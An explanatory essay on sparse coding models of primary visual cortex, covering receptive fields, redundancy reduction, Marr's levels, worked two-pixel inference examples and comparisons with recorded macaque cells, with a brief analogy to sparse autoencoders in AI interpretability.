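# What sparse coding models of the visual cortex show about inferring mechanism from representation

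## The visual cortex, efficient coding and the step from fit to mechanism

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes. According to the theory of sparse coding, V1 describes each image by activating only a few of its many neurons, each of which stands for a pattern that is common in natural scenes. The theory owes much of its standing to a 1996 result. Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe photographs of nature with few active units, and the units came to resemble V1 neurons. Neuroscientists have disagreed ever since about whether this resemblance shows how V1 computes, what V1 is for, or only what photographs are like.

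### What V1 neurons respond to

Light strikes the photoreceptors of the retina, and their signals reach the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. The optic nerve runs to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain whose cells send fibres to V1. Physiologists describe a neuron anywhere along this route by its receptive field, which is the pattern of light and dark, at a particular place in the visual field, that changes the neuron's firing.

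The classic account of receptive fields in V1 is Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They recorded from single neurons in anaesthetised cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. Cells in the retina and the geniculate nucleus have round fields, in which light in the centre excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it, or the reverse. They found no cells of this kind in V1. They classed 233 of the 303 cortical cells in their sample as "simple". A simple cell's field consists of excitatory and inhibitory regions lying side by side, with straight parallel borders. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, so a map made with small spots can usually predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes. The best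 stationary stimulus for many of these cells was a narrow slit of light, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually reduced the response sharply or abolished it.

The other 70 cells were "complex". Spot maps did not predict their responses, and spots often produced no usable map. One cell responded only to a horizontal slit, but the slit's exact position within a field three degrees across was not critical. The counts for the two classes are slightly uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that further testing might have shown some of these to be complex.

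Three adjectives for the simple cell's field recur throughout the literature. The field is *localized*, since it covers a small patch of the scene. It is *oriented*, since it has a preferred angle. And it is *bandpass*: the cell responds to stripes of a certain range of widths and much less to stripes that are far broader or far finer. A Gabor function has all three properties. It is a grating of light and dark stripes that fades out with distance from a central point, and its formula is a bell curve multiplied by a wave:

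h(x, y) = A · exp(−x²/2σ₁² − y²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πfx + φ)

Here x is the distance across the stripes and y is the distance along them, with the axes shifted and rotated to fit the cell. A is the strength of the response, σ₁ and σ₂ set how quickly the pattern fades in each direction, and f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field. The phase φ sets the position of the stripes under the bell curve. With φ = 0 the field is symmetric about a central stripe, and with φ = π/2 it has a bright side and a dark side, like an edge.

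Jones and Palmer (1987) found that Gabor functions describe most spatial aspects of simple cells in cats. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, found the same in macaque monkeys, using 70 cells that remained after he excluded 37 measurements in which the eyes might have moved. His sample also included cells with blob-like fields and little preference for orientation, so "localized, oriented and bandpass" does not describe every cell in V1. A good Gabor fit condenses a map of responses into a few numbers, but it does not explain why the cell has that map or what circuit produces it.

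### Redundancy in images and in nerves

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) asked what the relay stations of the senses might be for. He compared a physiologist who doesn't know their function to someone who examines a wing without knowing that birds fly, and who can see the muscles and feathers but make little sense of them. He offered three possible answers and gave most space to the idea that the relay stations remove redundancy.

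Redundancy is a term from information theory. If messages carry H units of information on average and last a time T, and the channel can carry at most C units per unit of time, then the redundancy is 1 − H/(CT), the share of the channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Barlow proposed that a relay recodes its input to reduce this share while losing little information. He treated the average rate of impulses as the only thing a relay could vary, so reducing redundancy meant using fewer impulses. The relay would use outputs with few impulses for common inputs and keep those with many impulses for rare ones.

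His smallest example is a relay with two input fibres and two output fibres. In a short interval each fibre either carries an impulse or does not, so there are four possible inputs, four possible outputs and 24 ways to pair them without losing information. If both input fibres fire in 70% of intervals, only the first in 15%, neither in 10% and only the second in 5%, the input averages 1.6 impulses per interval. The relay can instead represent the most common input with no impulses, the next two with a single impulse on different output fibres, and the rarest with an impulse on both. The output then averages 0.35 impulses per interval, and the input can still be recovered exactly.

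The saving depends entirely on some inputs being more common than others, and in natural images these differences are very large. Almost none of the possible arrays of pixels look like a scene. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews the evidence. Neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, and the similarity weakens with distance. Daniel Kersten deleted pixels from digital pictures with 16 grey levels and asked people to guess the missing values. Each pixel could carry 4 bits, but Kersten estimated from the rate of correct guesses that it carried only about 1.4 bits of new information, leaving roughly two thirds of the capacity unused. The power of an image, meaning the strength of its variation, also falls off approximately as one over the square of the spatial frequency, so coarse variation dominates fine detail.

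These facts mostly concern pairs of points, but the structure that makes an image look like a scene involves many points at once. Lines and contours remain plainly visible in a photograph after processing has removed the correlations between its points. Conversely, random noise with the same power at each frequency as a photograph contains no edges. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) proposed sparseness as the goal of a code that captures such structure, and reported that a network trained for sparseness developed localized, oriented, bandpass receptive fields.

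Sparse coding differs from Barlow's idea of removing redundancy, although he did speculate in 1961 that at the highest level a whole sensory scene might activate very few units, or even one. As Barlow (2001) pointed out in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, a code that really compresses its input typically keeps many neurons active at once, at high and nearly equal rates. The anatomy is also evidence against compression in V1, which probably has about a billion neurons in humans, while the two optic nerves contain just over two million fibres. Barlow concluded that he had been wrong to stress compression but right to stress redundancy, which the brain needs to recognise because it carries knowledge about the environment. He now thought that coding should make hidden regularities explicit. He also argued that learning goes better when different inputs activate different neurons, since the brain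 can then count how often each input occurs. The case for a sparse code in V1 therefore rests on its usefulness for later processing, not on a need to compress images.

### Goals, algorithms and mechanisms

Barlow called his proposals "orientating ideas" and denied that they were detailed hypotheses about mechanism. The standard way to distinguish the two comes from Marr's *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982). Using a supermarket cash register as his example, Marr held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires answers at three levels.

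At the top level, the question is what the device does and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: the order of the goods should not matter, buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr noted that these conditions define addition uniquely. At the middle level, the question is how the device does it. The register needs a representation of numbers, such as decimal digits, and an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. At the bottom level, the question is what physical parts, such as gears or transistors, carry out the steps.

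Marr defines a *representation* as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. The choice of representation affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten, for example, are easy to recognise in decimal but not in binary, and the opposite is true of powers of two. An *objective* is a top-level goal expressed as a quantity to maximise or minimise. For the register, it could be the number of wrong totals. For a sparse coding model, it combines the error in describing an image with a penalty for activity.

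For *mechanism*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers now share: parts whose activities and interactions, through their organisation, are responsible for some phenomenon. In Marr's scheme this takes in the algorithm as actual parts carry it out. (An earlier version of the scheme, which Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, set out, had four levels, with mechanisms on a level of their own between algorithms and hardware.)

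A shopper with a year's worth of receipts can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the register adds, but not whether it works in decimal throughout or converts the prices to binary, adds, and converts back. Both designs exist, and both print the same totals. A third machine might look up totals in a precomputed table instead of adding. Marr met the same difficulty in his own research. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for matching the images in the left and right eyes, both based on the same theory of what the matching had to achieve. Experiments on human perception counted against the first algorithm and favoured the second, so a correct theory of the goal was not enough to identify the procedure the brain follows. Marr thought the goal was the best place to start, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. He also urged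 "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms and representations from recordings of neurons.

### The inference in four premises

Anyone who infers how V1 works from the 1996 result is in something like the shopper's position. That step requires four premises, which use two terms. A *dictionary* is a learned set of patterns whose weighted sums approximate the data. *Sparse inference* is the process of finding weights that describe a given image well while keeping few of them active.

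1. Resemblance: a dictionary trained for sparseness on natural images resembles the receptive fields of V1.
2. Exclusivity: a different objective would not have produced the resemblance.
3. Realisation: V1 produces its responses by carrying out sparse inference.
4. Use: later stages of the brain rely on the resulting code.

Conclusion: sparse coding is how V1 works.

Exclusivity matters because evidence favours a theory only to the extent that its rivals make that evidence less likely. Suppose sparse coding had a 90% chance of yielding Gabor-like units and a rival theory had an 80% chance. Finding such units would then multiply the odds in favour of sparse coding by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. The resemblance would strongly support sparse coding only if the rival theory made such units improbable.

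Requiring realisation guards against mistaking a look-up table for a circuit that computes sparse codes. Even if evolution or early visual experience shaped V1's connections under pressure towards sparseness, the finished circuit might just apply fixed filters to each image, without searching for a sparse description. Observing that few V1 neurons fire at a time would not settle whether the circuit performs such a search. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues warn in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019) that sparse activity in a brain area does not imply that the area implements a sparse coding scheme.

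Whether Use is superfluous depends on the phenomenon one wants to explain, because what belongs to a mechanism depends on what it is a mechanism of. V1 could run sparse inference even if no other area used the result, so the first three premises are enough to explain the firing of V1 neurons, but explaining seeing also requires that the code affect later processing. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates three senses of "representation". An internal state may carry information about the world, carry it in a format that later stages could exploit, or affect what the system does. The signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before it can guide action. A simple cell's firing correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a scrap of texture, so if correlation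 is enough for representation, the cell represents all of these at once.

Simoncelli and Olshausen acknowledged that the most serious weakness of the efficient coding hypothesis is that it ignores the implementation and the task, which are roughly the subjects of Realisation and Use.

Weaker conclusions require fewer assumptions. The claim that a sparse dictionary summarizes the shapes of V1 receptive fields well requires only Resemblance. The claim that the resemblance mainly reflects what photographs are like is better supported if Exclusivity fails, because when many objectives lead to similar units, the images they have in common become the more likely cause.

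One intermediate claim is that the purpose of V1 is to produce a sparse code. Efficient coding is often a claim about purpose, and Simoncelli (2003) presented it as one about early visual processing. Such a claim doesn't need Realisation, since any circuit with a sparse output would serve the purpose. Whether it needs Use depends on the benefit of sparseness. If the benefit is that fewer impulses save energy, it arises in V1 itself. If the benefit is easier learning, as Barlow later argued, some later stage has to learn from the code. Either way, the claim needs Exclusivity, or other evidence that pressure towards sparseness, rather than towards something correlated with it, shaped the cells.

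People who inspect AI models now face the same kind of inference. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's internal activity from a few active units, and many of the units respond to things a person can name. This doesn't establish that the model computes with those things, though it is easy to believe that it does. People who oversee the model have good reason to hope so, because they need to know what its behaviour depends on. But Baker and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers commonly count any function of the input as a representation of it. By that standard, a unit could respond reliably to false statements in a text without affecting what the model writes next. A monitor built on that unit would detect a real property of the text but might provide no information about why the model acts as it does.

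## How a sparse code is computed and learned

The 1996 model consists of two nested procedures. The inner one finds the coefficients for a single image, and the outer one slowly changes the dictionary over many thousands of images. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, liken the inner procedure to perception and the outer one to learning, whether through development or evolution. The premise of Realisation concerns only the inner procedure. To judge whether V1 carries it out, we need to know what it produces and how this differs from the output of fixed filters.

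### The cost of a description

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, start from the assumption that a small patch of an image is a weighted sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y). Each φᵢ is a dictionary element, a small image also called a basis function, and aᵢ is its coefficient. The dictionary is the same for every patch, but the coefficients change. A negative coefficient swaps the light and dark parts of its element.

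A good description has a low cost E:

E = ½ Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first sum runs over the pixels and measures how far the weighted sum of elements is from the actual patch. The second runs over the coefficients and charges for activity. The constant λ sets how much error is worth accepting for a sparser description, and σ sets the scale on which a coefficient counts as large. (Olshausen and Field leave out the ½, which only changes the scale of λ.)

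The penalty S has to be lower when activity is concentrated in a few units than when many units share it. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got qualitatively similar results from all three. Two pairs of coefficients, (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), show why these work. The squares add up to 1 in both pairs, but the first has one active unit and the second has two. The absolute-value penalty is 1 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. With log(1 + x²), the penalties are 0.69 and 0.81. A penalty on the squares would be 1 for both, so it would not favour the sparser pair.

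### Sparse inference

The inner procedure keeps the dictionary fixed and adjusts the coefficients until the cost stops falling. Each coefficient changes at a rate proportional to

bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(aᵢ/σ)

The first term, bᵢ = Σ φᵢ(x, y) I(x, y), is the filter response. It multiplies the patch by the element, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products, so it is large when the patch resembles the element.

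The second term makes the units compete. Cᵢⱼ = Σ φᵢ(x, y) φⱼ(x, y) measures how much two elements overlap. An active unit j inhibits every unit with a similar element, in proportion to the overlap and to its own coefficient. Together, the first two terms equal the filter's response to the part of the patch that the current description leaves out. This remainder drives each unit, and it equals the whole patch only at the start, when all coefficients are zero.

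The third term, in which S′ is the slope of the penalty, pulls the coefficient towards zero. With the absolute-value penalty, the pull has the same strength at every size, and a unit whose remaining drive is weaker than the pull stays at exactly zero. With log(1 + x²), the pull is weak for large coefficients and, relative to their size, strong for small ones. But this penalty is flat at zero, so it makes most coefficients very small but not exactly zero. Olshausen and Field used it for their main experiment, so most of their units were only nearly silent for any given patch.

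### Explaining away in a two-pixel image

Statisticians call this sort of competition explaining away. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with wet grass, which rain or a sprinkler could have caused. A wet roof is evidence for rain. It also makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on, but only because rain accounts for the wet grass.

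The same thing happens in a patch of two pixels with a dictionary of three elements. The element (1, 0) is light in the first pixel only, (0, 1) is light in the second only, and (0.707, 0.707) is light in both. The input is (1, 1). The filter responses are 1, 1 and 1.414, so a bank of filters would indicate that all three patterns are present. Using those responses as coefficients would give a reconstruction of (2, 2), twice as bright as the input, because the elements overlap and the same light counts twice.

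With an absolute-value penalty, λ = 0.2 and σ = 1, sparse inference gives the coefficients 0, 0 and 1.214. The third element can match the input exactly with a coefficient of 1.414, but the penalty reduces this by 0.2. The third element's overlap with the first is 0.707, so the third unit subtracts 0.707 × 1.214, or about 0.86, from the first unit's drive of 1. The remaining 0.14 is less than the penalty's pull of 0.2 towards zero, so the first unit stays silent. The second unit stays silent for the same reason. The error and penalty terms sum to 0.26, compared with 0.36 when only the first two elements are used, with their best coefficients of 0.8 each.

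Two more inputs to the same dictionary show how far coefficients and filter responses can diverge:

| Input | Filter responses | Coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 0, 0, 1.21 |
| (1.4, 0.6) | 1.4, 0.6, 1.41 | 0.68, 0, 0.73 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.71 | 0.8, 0, 0 |

From the first row to the second, some light moves from the second pixel to the first. The third filter response doesn't change, but the third coefficient drops by 40%, because the first element now accounts better for part of the light. No formula that takes only the third filter response could produce both 1.21 and 0.73. Vafaii and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for elements that are either present or absent in a noisy input. If an element partly overlaps another, no function of a single weighted sum of the pixels always gives the correct probability that the element is present.

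In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) looked for this drop in networks they had trained on natural images. For 100 model neurons at each dictionary size, they changed the input in directions that leave the neuron's filter response the same. In nearly all the directions relevant to the data, the neuron's output fell as the input moved away from the neuron's preferred pattern.

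The last row of the table matters when comparing the model with physiology. An experimenter might map the third unit with single spots of light, much as Hubel and Wiesel mapped cells in the cat. A spot on either pixel, however bright, would leave the third coefficient at zero, because one of the single-pixel elements always accounts for it better. The map would be blank even though the unit responds strongly when both pixels are lit.

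"What the third unit represents" could mean four things. Its dictionary element, (0.707, 0.707), is what the unit adds to the reconstruction. Its filter response to the input (1, 1) is 1.414, which depends only on that input and that element. Its coefficient for the same input is 1.214, which also depends on every other element in the dictionary. *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model* (2021) describes the coefficient as the contribution of an element to rebuilding the image, in contrast to a linear filter response. The unit's measured receptive field is the map of how its coefficient responds to test stimuli, and here that map is empty. The coefficient corresponds to a neuron's firing in the model, so the measured receptive field is the right one of the four to compare with a map from a real cell.

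### The penalty as a prior probability

Olshausen and Field presented the cost as a trade-off between accuracy and activity. George Harpur pointed out to them that it also has a meaning in terms of probability. Suppose that a patch really does come about by adding up dictionary elements and then some random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose also that, before seeing the patch, one has some expectation P(a) about the coefficients, called a prior. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the coefficients in the light of the patch:

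P(a | I) ∝ P(I | a) · P(a)

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which the first factor becomes the squared error divided by twice the variance of the noise and the second becomes the penalty. Minimising E is therefore the same as finding the most probable coefficients. The absolute-value penalty corresponds to a prior that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, and log(1 + x²) corresponds to a Cauchy prior, which has a peak at zero and very heavy tails. If the prior is proportional to exp(−θ|aᵢ|) and σ = 1, then λ equals θ times the variance of the noise, so the noisier the image, the more the coefficients depend on the prior expectation that most of them are near zero.

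Stating the model's assumptions about images explicitly allows them to be checked, though it changes none of the numbers that the algorithm produces. The model assumes that each coefficient is usually close to zero and occasionally large, and that the coefficients are independent of one another. Lewicki and Olshausen found that coefficients computed with a learned dictionary did not follow the assumed exponential shape particularly well. In *What I think the other 85% is doing*, Olshausen lists the independence assumption among the model's problems, because the coefficients depend strongly on one another. A sparse prior describes natural images better than a Gaussian one does, but still only roughly.

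### Learning the dictionary

After the inner procedure has settled for a batch of patches, the outer one changes each element a little:

Δφᵢ(x, y) = η ⟨aᵢ [I(x, y) − Î(x, y)]⟩

Here Î is the reconstruction, η is a small learning rate, and the angle brackets stand for an average over patches. Each element moves towards the error that remained while it was active. Elements with a coefficient of zero do not change.

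In the two-pixel example, the input (1, 1) activates only the third element and leaves an error of (0.14, 0.14), so the rule lengthens that element without turning it. The input (1.4, 0.6) leaves an error of (0.20, 0.08), which turns the third element slightly towards the first pixel. Over many patches, these small turns add up if the errors have something in common and otherwise cancel.

If an element doubles in length and its coefficient halves, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls, so learning could keep lowering the penalty just by lengthening the elements. Olshausen and Field prevented this by adjusting the length of each element so that all coefficients kept the same variance. Lewicki and Olshausen trace the problem to a shortcut in the 1996 algorithm, which uses only the most probable coefficients for each patch. Strictly, learning should average over all the coefficients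 that could plausibly have produced the patch. Their version approximates this average, and the approximation adds a term to the learning rule and makes the separate length adjustment unnecessary.

### From artificial patterns to photographs

These rules contain no reference to edges, stripes or orientation. To check that the algorithm finds whatever elements the data contain, Olshausen and Field trained it on three sets of artificial images. Each image consisted of a few independently lit pixels in the first set, a few gratings that filled the image in the second, and a few overlapping Gabor functions in the third. Starting from random patterns, the algorithm recovered the elements used to make each set, so it does not turn every input into Gabor functions. The test was easy in one respect, because all three sets were built to fit the model's assumptions, which natural images fit only approximately.

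The main experiment used ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. A filter first boosted fine detail relative to coarse detail, because coarse variation would otherwise have dominated the squared error. It also removed the very finest detail, where the square grid of pixels causes distortions. The program then took patches of 16 by 16 pixels and learned 192 dictionary elements, starting with random ones and updating them after every 100 patches. The dictionary became stable after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

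The learned elements were oriented and bandpass, and almost all were localized, except those for the coarsest patterns. Together they covered the range of positions, orientations and scales. Olshausen and Field then mapped each unit with single-pixel spots. Because the elements of this dictionary cover many pixels, no map was blank like the one in the two-pixel example. In their companion paper of the same year, they report that the receptive fields looked much like the elements but were somewhat smaller, and they attribute the difference to the competition and the penalty.

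They also measured how much sparser training had made the code. The entropy of the coefficients, the average number of bits needed to specify one of them at a fixed precision, fell from 4.6 bits with the initial random dictionary to 4.0 after training. Kurtosis, a measure of how sharply a distribution peaks and how heavy its tails are, rose from 7 to 20. The squared error in describing the images was 10% of their variance. The program used the same penalty to compute the coefficients for both dictionaries. Sparse inference makes activity fairly sparse with any dictionary, so the rise in kurtosis from 7 to 20 is due to learning.

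The elements looked like V1 receptive fields, but their measurements matched less closely. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency), compared with about 1.5 in simple cells. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while the receptive fields of simple cells are about twice as long as they are wide. Olshausen and Field called these values "reasonably similar". Both measures had a standard deviation of 0.5 across the elements, so many individual elements fell within the range of real cells.

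The bandwidth also depends on choices that have nothing to do with V1. Lewicki and Olshausen trained their version on the same photographs and got an average of 1.8 octaves, wider than the 1 to 1.5 they quote for cells. They assumed about a thirtieth of the noise variance and a different prior. They note that these figures describe the dictionary elements, and that mapping the units with spots and gratings might have brought the figures closer to the physiology. It is hard to count either the 1.1 or the 1.8 as a prediction of sparse coding itself. The robust result is the qualitative one, that the elements are localized, oriented and bandpass.

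Olshausen and Field concluded that preserving information and keeping the code sparse are together sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. Their experiment established this sufficiency by showing that the two goals can produce receptive fields with these properties from photographs, which, as they remarked, already contain localized and oriented structure.

### Why principal components fail

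Earlier attempts to derive receptive fields from images often used principal components analysis. This method finds the pattern along which the image patches vary most, then the orthogonal pattern that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The resulting coefficients are uncorrelated, which makes the method a natural way to remove redundancy between pairs of units and a reasonable alternative to sparse coding.

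Olshausen and Field applied principal components analysis to patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Unlike V1 receptive fields, the 64 components spread over the whole patch, and most resembled no known receptive field. A few of the first ones looked oriented, but only because each combined a small number of very coarse waves. The most telling check used noise that had no edges but had the same strength at each spatial frequency as natural images. The components of this noise looked identical to those of the photographs, so the analysis was not finding edges in the photographs.

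This is because the method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which cannot reveal a line. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They generated one image that matched the picture's statistics for every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and it contained no lines. They generated another that matched the joint statistics of all nine pixels in three-by-three blocks, and short oriented pieces of line reappeared, even though the blocks were much smaller than the range of the pairs.

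Principal components analysis assumes that the data have a Gaussian distribution, which has no structure beyond correlations between pairs of pixels. To see how much this assumption reduces coding efficiency, Lewicki and Olshausen estimated how many bits per pixel several dictionaries need to encode natural patches of 8 by 8 pixels at the same precision. The learned sparse dictionary needed 4.69, principal components 5.43, and the raw pixels 5.79. They then repeated the comparison on artificial images of independent pixels, where the dictionary learned from photographs needed 7.45 bits and the raw pixels 4.89. The learned dictionary's advantage therefore comes from its match to natural images.

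Comparing sparse coding with principal components analysis rules out one rival explanation of V1. A cortex that only removed correlations between pairs of units, as principal components analysis does, would not have simple cells. But the comparison does not show that sparseness itself is responsible for them, because sparse coding also responds to structure among many pixels at once, which principal components analysis does not detect. Olshausen and Field expected that other objectives sensitive to such structure, such as statistical independence, might give similar results.

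### More elements than dimensions

The 1996 dictionary had 192 elements for 256 pixels, so by a simple count it was not overcomplete, although the filter had removed the finest detail and so reduced the effective number of dimensions below 256. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied dictionaries whose elements clearly outnumber the effective dimensions of the input. Such dictionaries are closer to V1, where Olshausen puts the ratio at about 25 to 1 in the cat.

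In an overcomplete dictionary some elements are weighted sums of others, so the image alone does not determine the coefficients. In the two-pixel dictionary, which has three elements for two dimensions, the coefficients (1, 1, 0) reproduce the input (1, 1) exactly, but so do (0, 0, 1.414), (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) and infinitely many others. Choosing between them requires a criterion other than accuracy. A penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, would give (0.5, 0.5, 0.707), with all three units active. It would also make every coefficient a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, so a bank of filters could compute it. The absolute-value penalty gives (0, 0, 1.414), and no fixed set of weights can reproduce how its coefficients depend on the image.

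Olshausen and Field reasoned that because a sparse code recruits only the elements it needs for a given image, a unit's output must depend nonlinearly on the image, even though the code models the image as a weighted sum of elements. Simple cells also deviate mildly from linear behaviour. In 1996 Olshausen and Field had used competition between units to obtain the dictionary, and a year later they presented it as a possible account of what cells do from moment to moment.

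Later work supports the idea that overcomplete codes need this competition. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (2016) examines how well dictionary learning works when fixed filters replace the inner procedure. In tests with 32-dimensional data, even the best of the methods began to fail once there were more than twice as many elements as dimensions. The methods also failed when very few elements were active at a time. Paiton and colleagues found that a neuron's output drops more steeply away from its preferred pattern as the dictionary grows. If V1 is overcomplete by a factor of 25 and computes a sparse code, its cells should differ from fixed filters considerably more than the units of the 1996 model do.

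It is less clear whether a larger dictionary describes images better. Lewicki and Sejnowski argued in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* that overcomplete dictionaries can approximate the statistics of the data more closely. But when Lewicki and Olshausen doubled the number of elements for natural patches, the estimated code length rose from 4.69 to 6.28 bits per pixel. They thought the likely cause was the assumption that coefficients are independent, which becomes less accurate as more elements overlap. Olshausen also notes that a small change in the image could drastically change which units are active. This is a risk when several elements describe the same thing almost equally well.

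Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, found that new types of elements appear as the ratio of elements to input dimensions approaches ten, and that these lack the classic Gabor shape. The familiar description of a sparse dictionary as a set of Gabor functions therefore applies only to dictionaries that are complete or modestly overcomplete, and V1 is more overcomplete than that.

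The 1997 paper's title ends with "a strategy employed by V1?", and the evidence at the time left that question open. The shapes of receptive fields were already known when Olshausen and Field built the model, and a cortex of fixed filters could have the same shapes. Olshausen and Field called competition between units a "potential explanation" for the mild nonlinearity of simple cells. It also led to predictions about how cells should interact when an animal views natural images, and to proposed experiments to test them. In the two-pixel example, the corresponding experiment is to change the input from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.6) and record from the third unit. Its response will stay at 1.41 if it is a fixed filter, but fall from 1.21 to 0.73 if it takes part in sparse inference.

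## What sparse coding explains in V1, and how much of V1 that covers

The agreement that Olshausen and Field found between their dictionary and simple cells was a fit rather than a prediction. A prediction is stronger evidence because it concerns data that played no part in choosing the model or setting its parameters, so nobody could have used those data to steer the model towards the right answer. It matters less when the data were collected. A measurement from 1965 can test a model from 1996 if the modellers did not use it.

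Since 1996, researchers have compared sparse coding's predictions with the exact shapes of receptive fields, responses to patterns larger and more complex than a spot, and the cells of animals that grew up with abnormal vision. The theory at first did worst on the shapes of receptive fields, even though they had made it famous.

### The shapes of receptive fields

"Localized, oriented and bandpass" is a loose description that a wide range of shapes would satisfy. Ringach made the comparison stricter by reducing each field to two numbers from its Gabor function:

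n₁ = σ₁f and n₂ = σ₂f

The numbers n₁ and n₂ are the field's width and length in units of its own stripe cycle. Moving, turning or enlarging a field leaves both unchanged, so they describe only its shape. Both are near zero for a round blob. n₁ is high for a field with many stripes, and n₂ is high for a field with a few long regions. The 70 macaque cells lay roughly along one curve, which ran from blobs to fields with several long regions.

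Ringach analysed the units of two models in the same way. One was a sparse coding network, whose receptive fields were mapped in a simulated experiment so that they could be compared with the maps from monkey cells. The other was independent component analysis, a related method that finds fixed filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. In both models, the units' fields had more stripes than those of the monkey cells, and hardly any were blobs. The sparse coding units did match the sharply tuned macaque cells in one detail, since the fields of both tended to have a light side and a dark side.

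Ringach considered it premature to reject either theory. The shapes depend on which photographs the modeller uses and how they are filtered, which algorithm finds the dictionary, and whether the images move, and nobody had studied these influences thoroughly. This defence is fair, but if changing such details can repair a mismatch, a match may also owe more to the details than to the theory.

Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, fixed the mismatch by changing the penalty. Their penalty adds a fixed amount λ for each active unit, regardless of how active it is. Turning on a unit with coefficient a can lower the error term by at most a²/2 (if its element has length 1), so it can lower the total of error and penalty only if a²/2 exceeds λ. With λ = 0.31, the value they used, the coefficients should be either exactly zero or at least 0.79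 in size.

Rehn and Sommer trained this network on photographs, with three times as many units as input dimensions, and compared it with 146 monkey cells that Ringach supplied. It developed blobs, edge detectors and fields with many stripes, and the spread of lengths and widths was close to that of the real cells. A version of the 1996 model with the same number of units again produced a narrow range of edge detectors. Rehn and Sommer's explanation is that so few units are active at a time in their network that each learns from a small and tightly selected sample of patches. The one remaining discrepancy was that the network's fields clustered more strongly around perfect symmetry and perfect asymmetry than real fields do.

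By the standard above, Rehn and Sommer's match to the diverse shapes of receptive fields is an adjustment, although the full title of their paper uses the word "predict". They set out to explain a mismatch that Ringach had already reported. They also tried values of λ that spanned several orders of magnitude and kept the one whose fields came closest to the recordings.

The adjustment is fairly constrained, though, because a single, coarsely chosen number leaves little room to shape a whole distribution of lengths, widths and symmetries. Rehn and Sommer gave the older model the same freedom, and it still failed. They also had a reason for the new penalty that was unrelated to receptive fields, namely that it saves energy. When they converted the codes into spikes, an ideal observer needed almost ten times fewer spikes to recognise a patch with the new network than with the old one.

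There are other ways to improve the model's fit to recorded receptive fields. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, cite work in which learned dictionaries matched macaque receptive fields much better once a neurally plausible network did the inference. Olshausen's highly overcomplete dictionaries also contained shapes other than Gabor functions. So the recorded shapes are compatible with sparse coding, but they do not show which version of it, if any, is right. Recordings of how cells combine their inputs might show this, because the versions differ in how units combine theirs. In the 1996 model, signals from other cortical units subtract from the input from the geniculate nucleus. In Rehn and Sommer's network, they act more like a gate, which lets a unit's signal through or blocks it.

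Even a perfect match of shapes would leave the premise of Realisation open, for a reason that Ringach works out in an appendix. Mapping a field with small, random stimuli keeps the coefficients close to zero. There a sparse coding network with a smooth penalty behaves almost linearly, and its maps are approximately the rows of

(ΦᵀΦ + κ1)⁻¹ Φᵀ

Here the columns of Φ are the dictionary elements, 1 is the identity matrix and κ is a positive constant that depends on the penalty. This expression doesn't depend on the image, so it describes a bank of fixed filters. Ringach checked it against maps from a simulation of the full network and found a correlation of 0.89. An experimenter who maps cells in this way would therefore see much the same receptive fields whether or not the cells compete.

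### Responses beyond the mapped field

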